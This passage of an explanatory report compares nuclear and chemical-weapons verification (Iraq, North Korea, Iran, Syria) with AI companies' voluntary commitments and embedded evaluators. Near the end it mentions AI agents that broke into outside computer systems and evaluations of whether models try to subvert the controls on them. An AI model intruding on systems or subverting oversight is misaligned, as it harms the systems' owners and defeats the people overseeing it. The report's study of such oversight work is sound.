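Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969. Thorne, a senior safeguards official who later joined the inspections there, wrote that the agency knew only what it saw on two visits a year to Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad. In an interview for PNNL, an American national laboratory, a participant in the later inspections recalled that the earlier inspectors had been heavily escorted and had visited only two or three facilities on the site. Iraq had built earth banks 30 to 40 metres high to protect against air attack, and these hid what was behind them. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Iraq outwardly complied in full.

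After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear programme and gave inspectors much wider powers. On 27 April, Iraq declared only the nuclear material that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already knew about, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The first inspection after that seemed to go well. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) describes Iraqi staff helping with the measurements and leading inspectors to pits in farmland where they had buried uranium fuel during the bombing.

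The second team located suspicious equipment in military camps, but Iraqi personnel refused to let the inspectors in. While some inspectors waited at a front gate, others photographed a convoy leaving by the back, and the Iraqis fired warning shots. From this and other evidence, the team concluded that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the type that can explode. According to the IAEA, Iraq was using powerful magnets, as the United States had during the Second World War. A later team found that Iraq had also made and separated plutonium, without declaring it, in facilities that the agency was inspecting.

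ExportControls.info reports that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to turn the highly enriched uranium in its inspected reactor fuel into a weapon. The programme was discovered in 1995, after a senior Iraqi official defected. Inspectors visited twice a year, so a government that diverted such fuel the day after a visit could have had almost six months before they returned. According to the IAEA, Iraq diverted no fuel only because wartime bombing had damaged the installations it needed.

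Other governments had some idea of what Iraq was doing, but the IAEA complained in a 1997 article that no state with strong suspicions had disclosed them. The agency had no satellites or spies of its own, so it would have had trouble choosing where to look even if it had been willing to demand a special inspection.

### New methods, then a new agreement

The agency first made changes that needed no new treaty. In 1992 its Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections at undeclared sites. The board also asked governments to report a new nuclear facility when they decided to build it, rather than six months before nuclear material arrived. The agency also began to accept intelligence from member states.

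Inspectors soon tried the new approach in North Korea. They wiped surfaces at a nuclear site with cloths and had laboratories analyse the dust, because particles too small to see can reveal what a plant has produced. The results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993, the agency asked for a special inspection of both.

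South Africa gave inspectors practice in judging an entire national nuclear programme with the government's help. According to SIPRI (2023), it secretly dismantled its seven nuclear devices by 1991 and declared them in 1993. The agency then launched Programme 93+2, a plan to overhaul its methods in two years. From 1995 it routinely took dust samples in places inspectors could already enter. Other measures required more access than existing agreements allowed, so governments negotiated a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. The board approved a model text in 1997.

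A country that accepts the protocol must describe its entire nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already there for another inspection. They can also take samples, and visit undeclared places to resolve doubts about the country's account. The country may cover equipment or restrict their route to protect secrets, but it must make a reasonable effort to answer their questions another way.

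Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the buildings behind the banks at Tuwaitha and open any of them at short notice. It could still have put the whole programme elsewhere, and inspectors would then have needed a tip or a mistake in Iraq's paperwork to know where to go.

### Who accepted the protocol

At the end of 2024 the protocol was in force in 143 countries, including Iraq, which had brought it into force in 2012, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. The total also includes the five recognised nuclear powers and India, whose protocols are narrower in effect because these countries may keep weapons programmes outside the inspections. In June 2026 Japan counted 140 countries that had both the protocol and an agreement covering all their nuclear material (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント(清水知足公使)(英語)*,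 2026).

After a country accepts the protocol, the agency has to study its whole nuclear programme before it will say that it has found no sign of undeclared material. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency has reached that conclusion for 75 countries and is still evaluating 63 others.

Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela were not on the agency's list, while Algeria, Belarus, Iran and Malaysia had signed but not ratified. A country may refuse for reasons other than wanting a bomb. Brazil and Argentina, for example, both enrich uranium and have technology to protect, and they inspect each other's facilities through a joint agency.

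The protocol stayed voluntary because the treaty obliges members to accept safeguards but not this addition, so the board could approve a model without being able to impose it. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reports that Programme 93+2 had enormous support at first, but that some governments hesitated once they saw the burdens it might place on them. Many countries without nuclear weapons also resented new duties while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament initiative, Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards, and a draft for a conference of the treaty's members described joining the protocol as each state's sovereign decision.

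Suppliers of nuclear technology can make the protocol a condition of trade, but the United States has just declined to do so with Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) explains that the agreement could give Saudi Arabia American enrichment technology, and that it replaces the protocol with extra checks only at sites where the two countries cooperate. Inspectors would have no additional right to visit uranium mines or follow up evidence of secret work elsewhere. They could be confined to the sites Saudi Arabia declares, much as they were in Iraq in the 1980s. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that the agreement should take effect in December.

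### Whether the treaty slowed the spread

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Four of them, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, either never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or left it. The low total could mean that the treaty worked or that most countries never wanted the bomb.

Political scientists have tried to separate the two explanations statistically. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) found that treaty members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation worldwide. Their comparison is open to the objection that Downs and colleagues raised about easy treaties, because countries that didn't want the bomb had the least reason to stay out.

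In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) addressed that problem by estimating how inclined each country was to join the treaty, based partly on its general readiness to make treaty commitments. After adjusting for this, they found that members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

The main objection is that such a method can adjust only for what researchers can measure, which leaves out the most important factor, a government's private wish for the bomb. South Africa, for example, joined the treaty in 1991, after dismantling its weapons. It counts afterwards as a member without a weapons programme, although it had decided to give up its weapons before it joined. American pressure is another possible reason why members don't have weapons, since the United States pushed allies such as South Korea both to join and to abandon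 their weapons plans. Undiscovered programmes would also make the treaty look more effective than it is, and members have more reason than non-members to hide theirs.

Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding is still the best evidence that the treaty kept some governments from trying to build a bomb. It doesn't show how much the inspectors contributed, because membership brought legal, diplomatic and commercial consequences along with inspections. Most countries that considered a bomb made their decisions before the protocol existed, so if the effect is real, much of it came while the checks were weak.

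### What stronger checks secured in North Korea and Iran

In North Korea, the dust samples and photographs exposed a false declaration within about a year of the first inspections. North Korea then refused the special inspection and threatened to leave the treaty. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production, and inspectors watched the freeze for eight years. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled them, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iklé's question of what happens after detection applied here too, because nobody was willing to risk a war to enforce the treaty. Detection still gave other governments time, though they could have used it better.

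According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an exiled opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and the agency then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations. Iran in effect treated access as something it could offer and withdraw: it signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and followed it only for limited periods, most recently from January 2016 to February 2021.

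Even so, the agency knew a great deal about the material Iran had declared. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A bomb needs about 90 percent. The checks gave warning of how close Iran was to that level, but they could not stop it from enriching further because the treaty sets no limit on enrichment.

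The agency withdrew its inspectors after the attacks. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July, signed a new inspection arrangement in Cairo in September and declared it void in November, according to the text of an agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. A second war began in February 2026, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power plant. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council. On 13 November 2026 the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons, but it did not say that Iran had diverted any.

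Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that the United States, France, Germany and Britain demanded immediate access. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats ended, with credible guarantees against new ones. Iran may be using this as an excuse, but it is also the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, since a government that expects more air strikes has reason to hide its uranium whether or not it intends to build a bomb.

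Baker reports that the agency's strongest system, a full safeguards agreement with the protocol, has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but the system has not been tested much. North Korea never accepted the protocol and Iran never ratified it, so the two governments that most needed watching were not legally bound by it.

### What made the strengthening possible

The agency already had inspectors, laboratories and agreements with most of the world when the Iraqi programme came to light. It also had unused legal powers, so it could introduce some of the reforms without asking every government to sign a new agreement. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention learned of the Soviet and Iraqi germ programmes in the same decade, but they had to design an inspectorate from scratch, and their attempt failed in 2001.

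The scandal over Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme gave governments a reason to strengthen safeguards, but safeguards had not exposed the programme. It was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, and without that defeat the International Atomic Energy Agency might have gone on reporting no violations. Starting with weak checks on AI and strengthening them later carries the same risk, because weak checks may miss the breach that would persuade governments to improve them. The support for stronger safeguards that followed the scandal also faded within a few years.

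Governments still wanted the reactors, fuel and assurance about their neighbours that the treaty gave them, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Most of them lost little by accepting the protocol, since they had no secret programme to give up. The end of the Cold War probably helped as well, though the proposed inspections for germ weapons failed despite it.

Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear checks grew out of weaker ones. He studied only nuclear agreements, so his cases leave out the germ-weapons treaty, which has had no inspectors since 1975. Conditions are also less favourable in 2026 than they were in 1991. The NPT review conference in May was the third in a row to end without agreement, with Iran among the disputes, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Inspectors have lost track of enough uranium for about ten bombs,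 if Iran enriched it further, and governments have so far not given them new powers in response.

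## Syria's chemical weapons declarations: a false account under a strong treaty

Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, while inspectors were still uncovering Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, and gave it stronger checks than nuclear safeguards had at the time. The Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. It forbids them to make, keep or use chemical weapons and requires them to declare and destroy any they have. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance. Syria joined in 2013, gave the inspectors a false account of its weapons, and went on attacking its own people with sarin and chlorine.

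### What inspectors may do

A government that joins the Convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, where it keeps them, which plants made them and how it intends to destroy them. Inspectors visit the declared sites, measure and seal the stocks, and watch the destruction. Many ingredients of nerve agents also have commercial uses, so the Convention lists these chemicals, and companies that handle more than a certain amount must report it through their governments. Inspectors make routine visits to a selection of these civilian plants each year, usually with two to five days' notice.

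The lists leave out some chemicals that can kill. Chlorine is on none of them because cities use it to purify drinking water, so a government can legally hold tonnes of it. It counts as a chemical weapon only if somebody means to use it against people, so the ban depends on purpose, as the ban on germ weapons does.

Routine inspections check only what a government has declared. To check anything else, any member of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused government may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote against it within 12 hours of the request. Under the comprehensive nuclear test ban, inspectors would first need approval from that treaty's own council. The accused government may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before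 the inspectors land, and then has up to four and a half days to let them into the site. That is long enough to clean a laboratory, though the inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime.

No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. A demand is a public accusation that would embarrass the accuser if the inspectors found nothing, and the accuser might face a demand in return. Naming a particular building may also reveal how the accuser learned about it.

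### Syria joins under threat of air strikes

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes against Bashar al-Assad's government. On 14 September, Syria joined the Convention after staying out for sixteen years. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* describes this as a way to avoid the strikes, under pressure from the United States and from Russia, Syria's ally. The UN Security Council then made a disarmament plan binding on Syria and threatened further measures if Syria did not comply. Those measures would have required a separate vote, in which Russia could veto them.

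Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them ingredients for nerve agents. A ship carried the last of them out of the country in June 2014, during the civil war. An American vessel neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report to its members.

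Many people took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left. Al-Bab (2025), a blog on Middle Eastern politics, points out that the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria declared. John Kerry, then US secretary of state, made a similar mistake in July 2014 when he said on television that the deal had got "100 percent of the chemical weapons out".

### How inspectors tested the declaration

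In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to check whether Syria's declaration was complete. Its members took samples, interviewed people who had worked in the programme, and compared their findings with Syria's records. Dust or residue on equipment can contain traces of a nerve agent years after the agent was made. If the team found traces at a site where Syria had declared that the agent was never handled, Syrian officials had to give an innocent explanation or amend the declaration. In May 2015 Reuters, citing diplomats, reported that inspectors had found traces of sarin and VX, another nerve agent, at a military research site that Syria had not declared.

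By September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times because of what investigators discovered, according to Al-Bab (2021). Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, counts 20 amendments by October 2024 in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026). By then the OPCW had raised 26 issues. It has settled seven, and the other 19 involve large quantities of warfare agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

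The amendments support the Office of Technology Assessment's point that even a false declaration is useful. But Syria seems to have admitted mainly what the inspectors had already found.

Proving a declaration false is much easier than completing it. Suppose a country has 100 suspicious places, ten of which hold hidden weapons, and inspectors visit 20 chosen at random. They have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, which would be enough to prove the declaration false. Their chance of finding all ten is about one in 94 million. Real inspectors would choose their sites better, but they would still need somebody inside the programme to tell them whether they had found everything.

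### The attacks after 2013

The OPCW's investigators have attributed six attacks to Assad's forces, all of them after Syria joined the Convention. In March 2017 the air force dropped sarin on the town of Latamneh twice and chlorine on its hospital once. The others were at Kafr Zeita in 2016 and at Saraqib and Douma in 2018. At Kafr Zeita, according to the OPCW's monthly report for February 2026, a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine about 300 metres from a hospital. The gas injured 35 people the investigators could name and affected dozens more.

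Inspectors could draw conclusions more easily from the sarin. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Abdulghany (2026) explains that the Executive Council took the use of sarin in 2017 as proof that the earlier declaration and destruction had not covered the whole programme. Syria's air force should have had no sarin to drop if all the ingredients had left the country by 2014, so Syria had either kept some or made more.

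The chemistry also pointed to the government. Syrian weapons chemists added hexamine to stabilise their sarin, and Abdulghany describes it as a technical signature linking government forces to both the Ghouta and Latamneh attacks. Chlorine attacks are much weaker evidence of a false declaration, because Syria could have bought the chlorine lawfully. The clear breach in those attacks was the use of the gas.

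### Why the gaps stayed open

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Latamneh attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and settle the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the conference of all members suspended its rights to vote, sit on the Council and hold office in the organisation. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, citing the news agency AFP, reported 87 votes in favour, 34 abstentions and 15 votes against, including Russia, China, Iran and Syria. According to Newsday (2026), it was the first time that members had punished another member in this way.

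The punishment was mild, since Syrian diplomats could still attend meetings and submit documents. Assad's government was fighting a civil war with Russian help and probably did not care much about its vote at the OPCW. Al-Bab reported that Syria responded by cooperating even less. One open issue concerned an underground site at al-Nasiriyah, which Syria had declared as a former production facility. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit the site a month earlier, and the OPCW had to send three letters about it.

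Russia blocked stronger action. In November 2017 it vetoed the renewal of a joint inquiry by the United Nations and the OPCW, which had just blamed Assad's government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. It could also veto the measures that the Security Council had threatened in 2013. The United States did act without the Council, carrying out air strikes after the attacks on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Douma in 2018 (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). But the first strikes did not deter Assad from using chlorine at Douma a year later, which was the failure Iklé had warned about.

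A challenge inspection would probably not have helped. In September 2013, the Executive Council had already given inspectors the right to visit any Syrian site that another member linked to the programme. But they still needed Syrian officials to issue visas, escort them through a war zone and tell them the truth about what they saw. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council described "more than 11 years of obstruction".

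### What opened after December 2024

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria's obligations under the Convention did not change, but the new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised to cooperate, and the OPCW sent its first team the following March. Assad's government had declared 26 locations. The OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. If all of them were, his government had declared only about a fifth of its sites.

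Progress was slow at first. A report that the UN secretary-general sent to the Security Council (Guterres (2025), in *Letter dated 26 December 2025 from the Secretary-General*) shows that inspectors had visited 19 places in about ten months, 15 of which were suspected sites that Syria had never declared. At that rate they would need more than five years to visit all the suspected sites. The OPCW had also asked the new government for documents and for interviews with specific people, and was still waiting for most of what it had requested.

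Some evidence disappeared under the new government. In August 2025 former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo. On 10 December the OPCW asked Syria to record any movement of materials at suspected sites. Two weeks later somebody removed the cylinders. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, Syrian officials said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard the inspectors saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders. Somebody had also emptied more than a dozen large containers for chemical ingredients at the Aleppo site. The army opened an investigation. Carelessness seems at least as likely as a cover-up, since the new government gains little by protecting Assad's secrets, but inspectors may never learn what the cylinders held.

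The inspectors left in March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and returned when it was safer. In May they searched several undeclared places in the north, near the coast, and in central Syria, and found dozens of bombs and rockets. Abdulghany puts the total at more than 70 and also reports sarin ingredients, hexamine, mixing equipment and thousands of pages of documents. According to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that bombs in the cache matched those dropped on Latamneh and Khan Shaykhun.

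The stored bombs matched those the Syrian air force was using in 2017, which makes it harder to believe that Syria left them out unintentionally. Al-Bab had allowed that possibility for some of the early omissions. Britain told the Security Council that the find was further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other governments. Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame and said that the organisation had "long ago compromised itself".

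### The corrected declaration

On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration again to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites that Assad's officials had left out. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's suspended rights by consensus. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete everything the Council had demanded in 2020 first, and 19 issues were still open. But in November 2025 the treaty's members had agreed to let the Council take Syria's progress into account. DW lists the amended declaration among the reasons the OPCW gave, along with Syria's help for inspectors and its first steps towards destroying the weapons. The OPCW gave up some leverage, though the suspension had achieved nothing while Assad was in power. A government that discloses weapons its predecessor hid also needs some reward, or the next one in its position may stay silent.

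The Council also approved a plan to destroy some of the weapons at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus. In August inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs after adding them to its declaration. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) called this the first such effort since 2014. Syria's account differs slightly. At the OPCW's annual conference on 23 November, the minister Raed al-Saleh announced the destruction of a first chemical "missile", according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant one of the 42 bombs.

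Sabrina Dallafior, who now heads the OPCW, spoke to the conference the next day. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) quotes her as citing "important progress". The newspaper's Arabic edition reported her saying that in early November a team had identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. By then Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that the Syrian delegation asked for a joint timetable to finish the inspections and destruction.

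A shortage of money may now delay the work more than secrecy does. The OPCW is missing a quarter of its annual budget of $91 million, mostly because the United States has not paid its full share. Dallafior told OPCW staff that it would pause some activities in December, including deployments to Syria. By October the United States had paid only 20 percent of the €17 million it owed for 2026, a weapons expert told Reuters (The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026)). Abdulghany writes that the OPCW expects to need about €12.3 million more in 2027.

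Even a willing government may be unable to give a complete account of its chemical weapons. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told *Arms Control Today* in May that he did not believe Syria would ever have "a 100-percent accurate declaration", and that Israeli air strikes were part of the reason. After Assad fell, Israel bombed places where it knew or suspected that chemical weapons remained, to keep them from extremists. The strikes may have succeeded, but they also made it harder for inspectors to find out what had been there.

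### What the false declaration was worth

Syria would probably have kept its entire chemical arsenal if it had not joined the Convention. The armed group Islamic State seized much of the country in 2014, and OPCW investigators have since attributed a 2015 chemical attack on the town of Marea to the group. If the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had stayed in government depots, Islamic State might have captured some of them. Removing them reduced the danger to Syrians and their neighbours even though Syria's declaration was false.

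Assad also gained from the arrangement. He avoided the air strikes that Washington had threatened in 2013 and kept enough sarin to attack civilians four years later. By the "adequate" standard of the 1970s, the checks might have passed, because a few dozen hidden bombs would hardly have changed the military balance with Israel or Turkey. But they were enough to kill people in a Syrian town with no gas masks. The standard covers only whether a hidden remainder matters to the other governments in a treaty, so it leaves out the danger to the people Assad was bombing.

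The inspectors gave governments little reason for false security. By May 2026 the OPCW had issued 152 monthly reports on Syria, and it regularly told members that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. The claim of 100 percent came from Kerry, a politician who had negotiated the deal, as Dodge would expect.

The OPCW could refuse to certify Syria's declaration as complete because it treated that question separately from whether Syria had destroyed what it declared. Inspectors could check the destruction by measuring tanks and watching demolition crews. But only Syrians who had worked in the programme could say whether the declaration covered everything, and those who knew most served a government that had reason to lie. Nobody outside Syria had a full list of its bombs, and inspectors found more than 70 hidden bombs only after that government was gone. Likewise, only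 insiders could say whether a declaration of AI chips was complete, unless somebody else, such as the manufacturer, kept a record of where the chips went.

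## AI companies' voluntary commitments

Companies have made promises about AI since 2023, and researchers have tried to count how many the companies kept. Governments have made few such promises to each other, and most of those are too recent to judge.

The results apply only partly to states. A government can sue a company or turn its promise into law, and an unhappy employee can resign and talk to journalists at far less risk than a Soviet weapons scientist ran. These pressures should make companies easier to hold to their promises. But states usually exchange promises, and each can stop complying if the other stops. Most of the companies made their promises to a government or the public and got nothing from their competitors in return. Their record is therefore a poor guide to how often states would cheat. It is more useful for judging whether outsiders can tell if a promise about AI has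 been kept, and what happens to the promise when keeping it means falling behind a rival.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Their promises included having testers attack their models to find faults, protecting the models from theft, marking AI-generated images and sound, and reporting what their models could do. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

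Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in about 76 percent of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The team settled the disagreements by discussion and blamed many of them on the commitments' vague wording. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse there.

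The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9 percent in one passage, but the company scores it reports work out at 17.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. Several of the eleven companies do not mainly build models, and a company that describes its defences in detail helps thieves. The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, because a company that protects its models without saying so looks the same from outside as one that does nothing. The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-generated content, is also misleading, because companies that make no images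 or sound got credit automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

The companies did best where they had their own reasons to comply. All 16 reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share private information with the government. This resembles what Downs and colleagues describe as a shallow agreement, one that mostly requires what its members would have done anyway. In *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), Rishi Bommasani, one of the study's four authors, had already said it was unclear whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments.

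### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which risks from a company's models would be intolerable and what the company would do about them. The number of signatories later reached 20. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their own thresholds. According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), the frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

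Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found four frameworks by September 2024, only one of which, from the company Magic, came after the Seoul promise. By November 2025 there were at least twelve, more than half of them announced that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The deadline therefore probably prompted several companies to publish. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework about nine months after the deadline.

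The eight companies that broke their commitments include all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and five of the 17 other signatories. Three companies are too few to show that Chinese promises are less reliable, and 17 Chinese developers had made a similar set of commitments in China. Outsiders could see the breach in all eight cases, but the commitments carried no penalty. Iklé had warned that detection alone may not deter violations.

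The promise not to deploy dangerous models is much harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low marks. It acknowledged that low marks may be natural in a young field, but found many of the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

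### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise on its own in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was slightly softer: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

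Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Firstpost reported that Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense under those conditions, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic now promises safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Its own leaders would decide whether the conditions for a pause had been met, and it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

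This is the argument critics make against weakly checked treaties, that the honest party stops while the others go on, but here a company is making it about its own promise. It has some force, since a pause by one laboratory would not stop the rest. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Others could reasonably ask why any company should keep such a promise if Anthropic could not.

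Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is closer to withdrawing from a treaty than to cheating on it. But treaties commonly require notice before a member leaves so that the others can prepare, while Anthropic's change took effect on the day the company announced it. By 26 May it had issued three further versions, according to Anthropic's list. When a company can rewrite a promise at any time, the promise is much better evidence of what the company intends now than of what it will do under pressure.

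The risk reports gave outsiders something to examine. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Nobody could have tested the old promise to pause in this way until a pause was due.

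### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside computer systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Such evaluators are the closest thing the AI industry has to on-site inspectors, except that the company invites them and sets the terms.

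Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, by the Singaporean news outlet CNA. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

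Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have such terms. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the labs they assess.

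OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are narrower:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to assess whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
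- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say that this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to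 deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself described METR's scope as "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.)

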